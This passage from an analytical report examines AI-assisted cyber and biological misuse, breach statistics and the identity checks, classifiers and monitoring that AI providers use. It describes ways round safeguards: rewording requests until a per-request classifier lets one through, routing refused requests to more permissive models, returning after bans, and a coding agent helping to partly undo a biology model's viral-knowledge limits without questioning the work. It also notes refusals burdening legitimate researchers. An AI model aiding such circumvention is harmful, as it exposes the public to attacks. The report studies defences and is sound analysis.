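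| Toxins, for a national research programme | An account in an unsupported region | Computer-based redesign and progress reports | Little effect |

Each project could serve medicine as well as weapons. The orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus, which can help with vaccines, but knowing which genes affect a virus's strength also helps someone who wants to preserve or increase it. The influenza research could help public health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. A laboratory accident during that research could also cause an outbreak.

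Evading the regional limits is weak evidence of bad intent, because any scientist in those countries who wants to use Claude has to evade them. It is more worrying that a military institute was to carry out the chikungunya research, which aimed to give the virus new properties, and that the toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. Both could have innocent explanations, since armies also pay for vaccine research and scientists often guard unpublished results.

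Experts who read the report before publication disagreed, at least in tone, with Anthropic about how much it proved. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former American defence official, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Klein's description fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of the programmes, but the report doesn't establish that he is.

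Outsiders are unlikely to settle the question, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and the exact biological agents, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify the company's statements. The complaint is largely true of these five cases, but the Seoul case will go before prosecutors and perhaps a court.

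The cases also provide little evidence on whether AI has enlarged the pool. The scientists already had training, and some appeared to have suitable laboratories or virus samples. Anthropic estimated that the influenza researcher got limited, mostly clerical help. The hour spent on the orthopoxvirus grant application could have replaced weeks of writing, but not the laboratory work of culturing a virus.

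AI could still speed up such research, which matters if any of it is for weapons. This fits the argument that experts will get dangerous help from AI before novices do. Righetti's count of capable people excludes anyone directed by a state, so it would miss most of the risk from a state programme even if its other figures were right.

Anthropic banned accounts connected to the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The developer also set the platform to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's safeguards did push the influenza researcher towards models that gave less useful help. They did little in the two toxin cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

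Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily and that the law provides no equivalent protection. US congressman Greg Casar made the same complaint in remarks quoted by Common Dreams. The objection applies more strongly to the companies whose models accepted the requests Claude would have refused, because nothing required those companies to look for such cases or publish them.

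Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential, so the figure is not an estimate of weapons projects. Multiplying it by 12 would not give a yearly total, because research projects usually last longer than a month and would be counted more than once. The figure also leaves out researchers whom Anthropic could not connect to an institution. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

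### Looking for an ordinary business user

None of these cases shows an employee who learned to direct an agent at work and then used that skill for a serious cyber or biological attack. The Seoul suspect learned some of his skills from an employer, but that job was hacking, and it ended before such agents existed. The North Korean operatives were already part of a criminal scheme when they joined the companies.

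Some businesses and freelancers mixed lawful and harmful work. Anthropic found a team of Russian freelancers who used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Of the nine accounts it linked to them, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, and a consultant in Mali built a surveillance system for the state. These people already had the relevant professional skills, and their work involved neither network intrusion nor biology. Still, their cases show that a long record of normal business use does not guarantee that a customer's later use will be harmless.

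The absence of an ordinary employee from these cases is weak evidence that no such attackers exist. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. An office worker's use of an agent to break into one small company might be neither notable nor novel. Even a random sample of six serious operations, the number of cyber cases in the September report, would miss such attackers 53% of the time if they were behind one operation in ten.

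The choice of cases can also make attackers seem more or less skilled than they usually are. A provider looking for notable operations will tend to pick large, technically impressive ones, which experienced people are more likely to run. Journalists have an incentive to pick beginners, because a beginner who robs 14 companies makes a better story than a former penetration tester who does the same. Police cases depend on arrests, so they over-represent attackers who make mistakes or live where police can arrest them.

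The published cases also mainly show what people did with older or weaker models. In its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its newest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Their stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have used the models without getting caught.

A provider would find it especially hard to recognise an employee who turned to crime. If the employee used the company's API key in an attack, the provider would see much the same activity as if an outsider had stolen the key. The company might be able to tell from its own records which had happened, but it would have little reason to publish what it found.

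## Attack statistics: has harm grown with adoption?

Case reports cover only attacks that somebody chose to publicise, while breach and loss statistics cover many more, including unremarkable ones. Most of these statistics have risen, but the broadest series end in 2025, before the strongest agents came out, and none of them measures the number of attackers.

### Breaches and losses up to 2025

The telecoms company Verizon publishes one of the largest collections of breach data, with contributions from police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. Its latest Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), records more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025.

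Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Flaws overtook stolen logins as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share for stolen logins fell from 22% to 13%, but TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* attributes part of that fall to a change in categories. Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker talks someone into handing over access, as a separate category. Adding pretexting's 6% back would bring the stolen-login share to 19%.

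Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on delays in installing fixes than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that the data predate the boom in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The share of breaches that involve exploited flaws can also rise without the number of such breaches rising. For example, 31% of the new total would be about the same number as 20% of the old one if total breaches had fallen by 35%.

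Ransomware played a part in more than 10,000 breaches in Verizon's data, or 48% of the total, up from 44%. But 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. A gang whose victims pay less has to attack more of them to earn the same amount, so falling payments can increase the number of ransomware attacks.

Police figures mostly measure fraud. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, so the average loss per complaint rose about 7%. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Losses in the two data breach categories came to about $1.7 billion, or 8%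 of the total, so a large rise in serious intrusions could have little effect on the total.

The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls these figures a minimum, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. Someone might recognise a cloned voice on the phone, but a company whose intruder ran a coding agent would see only the intruder's commands.

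Figures from businesses have gaps too. In the United States, 36 states require companies to report breaches to a state agency, but only 21 make the reports public, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*. Insurance claims leave out uninsured firms. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's yearly survey of 602 breached organisations put the average cost at about $6 million, but an average cost doesn't show whether there were more breaches.

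### Twice as many flaws

Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The count comes from security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with AI's help. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

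A steady 1.4% share still means more exploited flaws, because the total number of flaws has doubled. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. If the share really held steady, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by that date, up from about 670 in all of 2025.

Direct counts show a smaller rise. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's monthly averages, which include zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's security researchers on the US government's list of flaws with confirmed attacks.

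| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 100,222 by 13 November | +108% |
| Exploited flaws, if the share is 1.4% | About 670 | About 1,400 by 13 November | +108% |
| Exploited flaws a month, Google | 10.5 | 18 (January–August) | +71% |
| Zero-days a month, Google | 8 | 11 (January–August) | +38% |
| Additions to the US government's list | – | – | +37% in a year |

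The government's list probably misses many exploited flaws. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, and watched attackers exploit eight of its flaws. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that none of the program's flaws was on the government's list. VulnCheck added all eight to its own list, so its count can rise because it sets up more decoys as well as because attackers exploit more flaws. Exploitation has clearly increased, but the size of the increase depends on whose list is used.

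The share of flaws that attackers exploit is also less meaningful than it looks. More organisations can now assign official numbers to flaws, which raises the total even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, therefore does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the total. It had recorded 57,883 flaws by the end of August, while another tracker had recorded 97,664 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, about two-fifths of the year's flaws up to mid-November were less than 11 weeks old, and attackers may still exploit more of them.

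The first attacks on the OpenEMR decoys came within 24 hours of VulnCheck assigning the flaws ID numbers. Verizon says AI has helped cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The OpenEMR attacks were that fast, but they don't show that AI was the reason.

### Why the statistics can't isolate AI

The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses. There were probably far fewer attackers than attacks, although the exact number is unclear because one person can use several addresses, and several people can share one.

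Agents could widen that gap. Suppose 1,000 attackers each break into two companies a year, making 2,000 break-ins. Ten of them start using agents and speed up 16-fold, as the suspect in Seoul did. Those ten now break into 320 companies a year, and the total rises by 15% to 2,300 with no new attackers. If instead 100 novices had joined and each broken into one company, the number of attackers would have grown by 10% but break-ins by only 5%. A 5% rise would be easy to miss in a series like the FBI's, where complaints grew by 17% in a year.

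AI-assisted attacks also look much like other attacks. Verizon and Anthropic found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions they studied involved uncommon techniques. So an investigator who finds a common technique in a victim's records learns almost nothing about whether the attacker used an agent.

Attackers sometimes leave signs that they used AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes an attempted attack through a previously unknown flaw, using code that Google believed AI had helped write. Google's reasons included comments that explained too much and an invented severity rating. An attacker who tidied up the code would have left fewer of these signs.

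Timing is also weak evidence. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly use AI tools rose from 15% to 45% in the same year that exploiting software flaws became the most common way for attackers to break in. But companies also had more known flaws to fix that year and took longer to fix them. Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. That may well be right, but the same attackers could be working faster.

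### The case that criminals have barely changed

In the most thorough sceptical study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They then added data up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 discussions closely.

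Most of the AI use they found was in bulk fraud, such as fake social media accounts, romance scams and websites built to collect advertising money. Coding assistants saved experienced programmers time but gave beginners little help, and more experienced members often mocked beginners' attempts to write malware. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude in large numbers for general programming, but newcomers still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it.

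The study's explanation is that a lack of technical skill was not what kept people out of cybercrime. Criminals already sell ready-made tools and rent out whole services, so beginners can use what experts built. Running a criminal business also takes administration, customers and a way to turn stolen goods into money. If so, AI adds little to the resources beginners already had, and many of the people it helps could already carry out common attacks.

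That argument applies best to crime committed for profit. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital or publish a political party's files does not need customers or a way to launder money. The technical work may be their main obstacle, and an agent could remove it.

People who learn from an agent are also hard to find on forums, because they have less reason to ask other hackers for help. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see closed groups or people who never post, but argue that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling tools or guides for it on the forums. However, when forum members asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the AI companies' own products. The lack of a criminal market for agents may therefore be due to hackers finding the legal products good enough.

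The forum data end before the suspect in Seoul began using an agent and before an OpenAI model solved AISI's hardest cyber range. The study is therefore good evidence that AI had not brought a wave of skilled newcomers to public forums by July 2026, but much weaker evidence about what novices could do with the agents on sale by the end of that year.

In July 2026, security researchers at VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI had helped discover (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). The French article *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* gives the figure as 1.3%, about the same as for flaws found by other methods. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. However, the figure depends on finders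 saying that they used AI, and attackers who find flaws that way have good reason not to disclose it.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks such doubts are out of date. He told Axios it was a "misconception" that the AI vulnerability race was still to come. His evidence shows that some attackers now use AI to develop attacks on unknown flaws. That finding is consistent with the forum study, because a few capable groups can do this while most beginners fail.

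### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, so much of the increase in recorded flaws is defenders' work. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, and the rest come from many researchers and firms. This range of finders may be the best sign in these statistics that AI has enlarged the pool of people who can do at least one step of an attack. But some of the increase must come from experienced researchers working faster, and finding a flaw is still far from breaking into a company and stealing its data.

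Software makers have fixed an unusually large number of flaws. Microsoft's monthly updates covered about 100 on average before June 2026, but the September update covered 975 and the October one 1,415. According to Hinton, attackers had already exploited three of the flaws in the September update and one of those in October's. Wilson (2026) points out in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer an update makes users.

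A fix protects a company only once the company installs it. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of listed flaws an organisation faced rose from 11 to 16. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough measure of exposure, which nearly doubled from 352 days to 688 before the surge in AI-found flaws had begun.

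The longer a flaw goes unpatched, the less skill an attacker may need, because other people publish code that exploits it. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, 87% of its total for 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common. When VulnCheck rejects a collection of code, it is usually because the collection contains no exploit. A beginner who copies code from the internet may therefore be no better off, but an agent could test the code and discard what doesn't work.

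Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run. Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts a dangerous transition, after which code will be harder to exploit than ever. In the simple model of the pool, this would raise the skill an attack requires and so shrink the pool. Both forecasts assume that companies install the fixes and that new software, much of it written by AI, has fewer flaws than the old.

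Better defences also make attack statistics harder to interpret, because the number of attackers could grow a lot without break-ins increasing. If agents doubled the number of attackers while better defences halved each attacker's chance of success, the number of break-ins would stay the same.

### What no known biological attack shows

Nobody has publicly identified a biological attack that AI helped someone carry out. Whether this is reassuring depends on how many attacks one would expect to see. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

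r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If no attacks have occurred, the upper end of a one-sided 95% range for the attack rate is one a year after three years, 0.3 a year after ten years, and 0.1 a year after 30 years. Three years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against a rate of ten a year but can't exclude a rate of one a year.

Even one catastrophic attack in a hundred years would matter. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 0.15% now and 1.05% with AI coaching. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 99.6% at the lower rate and 96.9% at the higher. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 49% chance after three years without an epidemic.

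The formula also holds only if investigators would recognise every AI-aided attack. They might miss some, because an outbreak can look natural and police may never learn what a suspect asked a chatbot. If they would recognise only half, the upper limit after three years doubles to two a year. The length of the quiet period is also open to dispute. If models have been good enough to help substantially for only six months, the relevant limit is six attacks a year.

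Failed attempts should be far more common than epidemics, so they could give an earlier warning. If police arrested a suspect and recovered their conversations with an AI model, those records would show how much the model had helped and where the plan failed. Such cases will help researchers estimate the size of the pool only if police look for these records and publish what they find.

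## Identity checks, trusted access and monitoring by those who sell agents

A person who wants to misuse an agent usually reaches it through several companies, and each knows something about the user that the others don't. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI expanded schemes that reserve some capabilities for customers who verify their identity, and both changed how they monitor business traffic. These measures could stop many people who have a capable agent from using it in an attack, but there is little public evidence on how well they work.

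### From the employee to the developer

Suppose an employee uses a coding tool from a software company, which buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The employer knows the employee's name and job, can inspect the agent's logs and can withdraw the tool. The software company sees requests from the employer's account and can close that account. Amazon deals with the software company and may never learn the employer's name. Anthropic's classifiers can block a dangerous request, but Anthropic may not know who typed it or whether the owner of the target network agreed to a security test.

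A reseller adds another account to this chain, as does a routing service, which forwards customers' requests to many developers' models. An honest reseller or routing service can ban a single customer, but if a dishonest one hides its customers, the developer can only close the whole account, which also cuts off lawful users.

Cloud platforms also differ in what a developer can examine afterwards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide to its scheme for security professionals, give these arrangements for its most capable models:

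| Route to Claude | Where stored conversations stay | Extra condition for verified security users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | With Anthropic | None |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic | Link the Amazon account |
| Amazon Bedrock | With Amazon | Have an exemption from the storage rule |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | With Google | Link the project and share data with Anthropic |
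| Microsoft Foundry | Customer sets storage for each subscription | Link the subscription |

Anthropic's scheme normally requires that a person can review automated warnings, which Bedrock does not yet support. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if Anthropic has excused them from storing conversations at all. This excludes most Bedrock customers but admits the ones whose activity would be hardest to investigate.

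OpenAI's verified customers can also use Bedrock, but the models OpenAI lists for them there are older than the newest ones it offers directly. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI warned when it expanded its scheme in April that it might limit access through third-party platforms, where it can see less about who is using its models and why.

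### Blocking one request at a time

Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that immediately block requests for clearly prohibited work, such as making ransomware. Guru and colleagues add that the company sends riskier dual-use work through its verification scheme, so that defenders can continue it after proving who they are.

Blocking certainly hinders users. Refusals slowed participants in RAND's chatbot trial, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It is harder to show that blocking stops attackers. No hackers are known to have used Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, but some may have escaped notice.

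A classifier that judges each request separately gives an attacker unlimited tries. If a reworded request has a 0.5% chance of getting past it, an attacker who tries 300 rewordings has a 78% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Each blocked request looks like an isolated mistake, but a system that examined all 300 together could easily recognise the pattern.

Harmful work can also look like ordinary programming. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an experiment with Evo 2, an open AI model of genetic sequences. Its developers had limited what it learned about viruses that infect people. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to partly undo that limit in one weekend, for about $760. The agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

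The experiment involved one person and no comparison group, and Lukosiute could draw on published code that an earlier expert team did not have. The altered model also showed no statistically significant improvement on viruses it had not already seen. Righetti and colleagues think its misuse risk is low because better models are already public. Even so, the lack of refusals supports their view that classifiers need more work to distinguish harmful from legitimate coding.

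### Storing conversations to find patterns

A single suspicious request is weak evidence, but many from the same user can add up. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as lawful users to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to about two in a million. Twenty from the same sender, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, which makes the chance roughly even. A provider that deletes each request after checking it can't combine them, so its estimate stays at about two in a million.

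Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument without the arithmetic. The most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Some of it involves stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without comparing an account's traffic with its usual behaviour.

In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days, even if those customers had zero data retention. By default, its staff cannot read these conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, for example after an automated warning. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

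Many businesses objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms may not be allowed to let a supplier keep some of the information they hold, and adding a supplier with access to sensitive data can require them to notify every client. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the new rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. The Stack reported that the policy had put some business customers off Fable 5.

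OpenAI offered an alternative in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some risks show up only across several interactions, but proposes to find them without letting its staff see the content. As Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) makes clear, the announcement set the company apart from its main rival. Anthropic then announced a similar system of its own:

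| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | With the customer, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that only the customer holds | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who gets the details of a warning | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff see | The type and severity of the suspected misuse | No review by staff required |
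| Timing | Tests with early customers in August 2026 | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 |

The two companies disagree much less now than in June. Both accept that automated systems have to compare requests over time, and both let the customer keep the data. Anthropic's version is free, but customers who store the data in their own cloud account pay the cloud company for storage.

Sending warnings to the customer works well when a thief has stolen a company's key or an employee is abusing the company's agent. The company has a strong reason to act and knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether anyone authorised a test. Warnings work badly if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives them. Anthropic still blocks dangerous requests as they arrive, and OpenAI can act on the limited signal it receives. But OpenAI cannot read the conversation to check a customer's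 explanation unless the customer agrees to share it.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible companies can use the Fable models with no stored conversations until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. These customers are probably easier to trust than most, but if someone stole one of their keys, investigators would have very little evidence. Even storing conversations for thirty days may not be enough. The suspect in Seoul used an agent to break into companies for 44 days, so by the end, a provider following the thirty-day rule could have deleted records from the first two weeks unless something had already raised a warning.

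Even with unlimited storage, a provider could not settle the hardest cases. If the user is a penetration tester, whose normal work produces all 20 suspicious requests in the example, those requests are no longer independent evidence, and the provider needs to know who the user is.

### Checking who the user is

Before giving individuals verified access, Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It asks companies for their legal name, address and registration number. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a similar government ID check at OpenAI. OpenAI's individual users also need a physical security key, a small device they must have with them to log in.

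These checks make a ban harder to evade, because a banned user needs another person's documents to return, not just a new email address. They also give police a name, but they don't show what a user intends. The suspect in Seoul used to carry out mock attacks for a security company, so he might well have passed an identity check and described his work convincingly.

Verification systems can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. Their owners had to reapply, and OpenAI apologised but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

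Anthropic's scheme for security work has had three tiers since October 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
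| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Background checks on staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, and the US government takes part |

Some requests are off limits in every tier, including extortion, destroying data on a large scale and anything with a stated malicious purpose. In-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Anthropic cannot check every approval, so this rule depends on applicants' honesty.

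OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a product called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Daybreak Red covers authorised mock attacks and is normally open only to businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run when its cyber safeguards were switched off. Blue users get the model with its standard safeguards, and only approved Red customers get fewer refusals. This restriction is sensible because Red is the smaller and more closely checked group.

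Employers decide who gets the extra capabilities, so their choices matter as agents spread through business. Anthropic advises companies to give them only to people who do security work. On its Team plan, however, Defense Access automatically covers every user. If a company with ten security staff and 90 other employees joins on that plan, one successful application loosens the restrictions for all 100. The 90 still can't use the agent to build attack tools, but nobody has checked them individually or asked why they need the extra access.

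Both companies also try to stop verified customers from passing their access on. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell it or build it into products for outsiders, and directs those who want to serve outsiders to a partner program. Anthropic approves each outside service separately. A security firm can use Claude for a client if the firm's own staff run the model and the client receives only finished work, but Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients instruct the model themselves. These rules address the main danger of resale, which is that unverified people could use the model, but a dishonest reseller would ignore them.

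Neither company's guide to its scheme gives the number of people approved, refused or later caught misusing their access. The last figure would be the most useful. A lower rate of misuse among verified users than among comparable unverified users would be some evidence that the checks deter or exclude attackers, though the verified group might have been more honest to begin with.

### Verified access for biologists

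OpenAI has three access routes for biologists, all of them for organisations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its main models to vetted organisations, and the special access program is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences, is available to eligible institutions as a research preview, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. An independent biologist therefore has fewer options than an independent security researcher. Anthropic's cyber scheme does not relax the company's biology safeguards.

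Sellers have good reason to judge the institution as well as the person. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting special access, and an individual working alone is unlikely to have any. The institution can also be the most revealing fact about a project. In the chikungunya case, the worrying detail was that a military institute would do the research, and a classifier checking only the paragraph submitted for editing could easily have missed it.

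Righetti and colleagues want developers of powerful biological AI models to verify users too. They do not expect this to be enough, and recommend that governments require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. They would also restrict new collections of data on dangerous viruses. These measures still work when an agent has helped someone get past every digital safeguard, because the attacker still needs a physical product or information that isn't public.

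### Stolen keys, regional limits and shared warnings

Verification is of little use if a thief can take over a verified account. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. If a key expires after seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. Anthropic already requires keys to expire within seven days for Defense Access. From 15 December 2026 it will not allow API keys in that tier, and it requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn them off. It recommends that software prove its identity each time and receive a temporary pass.

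OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, only from internet addresses that the customer has listed in advance. A key copied to a criminal's own computer would be useless. This does not stop an intruder who sends requests from inside the customer's network, or who has taken control of an agent that has valid credentials. These rules also cover only verified customers, and most of the keys that criminals find in published code belong to ordinary customers.

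Regional limits are cruder. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. This concern is reasonable for a firm whose government could order it to help with espionage, but regional limits also exclude honest defenders because of where they live. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report show how easily determined users can get round such limits.

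Developers can also warn one another. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and Guru and colleagues say this includes technical indicators and attackers' methods. Such sharing should help against attacks like the one on South Korean banks, which used models from several companies. How useful a warning is depends on how quickly it arrives and whether the recipient has kept enough data to search, so zero data retention at one company can weaken detection at another.

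Researchers can share safeguard weaknesses in the same way. Before publishing the Evo 2 experiment, Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to AI companies and government institutes and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days, as is common when disclosing software flaws. They don't report that any company changed its safeguards as a result.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

Verification is most likely to disadvantage honest users who can't easily prove they are honest. A small testing firm without one of the industry credentials that Anthropic recognises needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A tester who works alone can't meet these requirements. They favour established firms, which also have staff to handle the paperwork.

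Delay is another drawback. Anthropic admits that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, while VulnCheck saw attackers exploiting newly numbered flaws within a day. A criminal with a stolen key doesn't have to wait for approval. The companies reply that most defensive work needs no special access, since anyone can use Claude's ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. That is a good answer for a hospital installing patches, but not for a small firm that tests whether patches work.

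Privacy concerns and the burden on small firms partly overlap. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, and held discussions with a quarter of the 100 largest American companies and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers got an arrangement that suits them, but a five-person company with confidential data had no comparable influence and may lack staff who can run its own storage or interpret a warning.

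Trusted access and monitoring also give developers a great deal of power over other businesses. Forrester objects that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards "without any real public governance structure". Anthropic can narrow or withdraw verified access at its sole discretion, and it is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Even someone who agrees with each of these choices may find it strange that a private company makes them.

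*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the broader case against self-regulation. Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that Anthropic should set the rules, because it is winning that competition. Amodei is asking for rules that would bind Anthropic too. This doesn't fully answer Karpf's objection, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business.

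### What the law requires of sellers

Most of the legal duties fall on developers. The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, and suggests measures such as limiting access to vetted users. A company that only resells access to someone else's model does not normally have these duties.

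California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Neither law requires developers, cloud platforms or resellers to check the identity of every customer.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. But the rule concerns rented computing power, and an attacker who uses an already trained model through an app needs very little of that.

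The federal measures that Amodei wants would not fill this gap either, because they would test what developers build without requiring resellers to know their customers. In June 2026, he argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyber, biological and other risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November proposal adds evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies and a power to block models that become more capable without becoming safer (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). For now, resellers' main obligations come from their contracts, and the usual penalty for breaking one is losing access.

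### Holding models back

A developer can also restrict a whole model. In April 2026, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI giving more defenders access after checking them. Anthropic also used its restricted-release program, Project Glasswing, to study the model's offensive abilities before criminals could use them.

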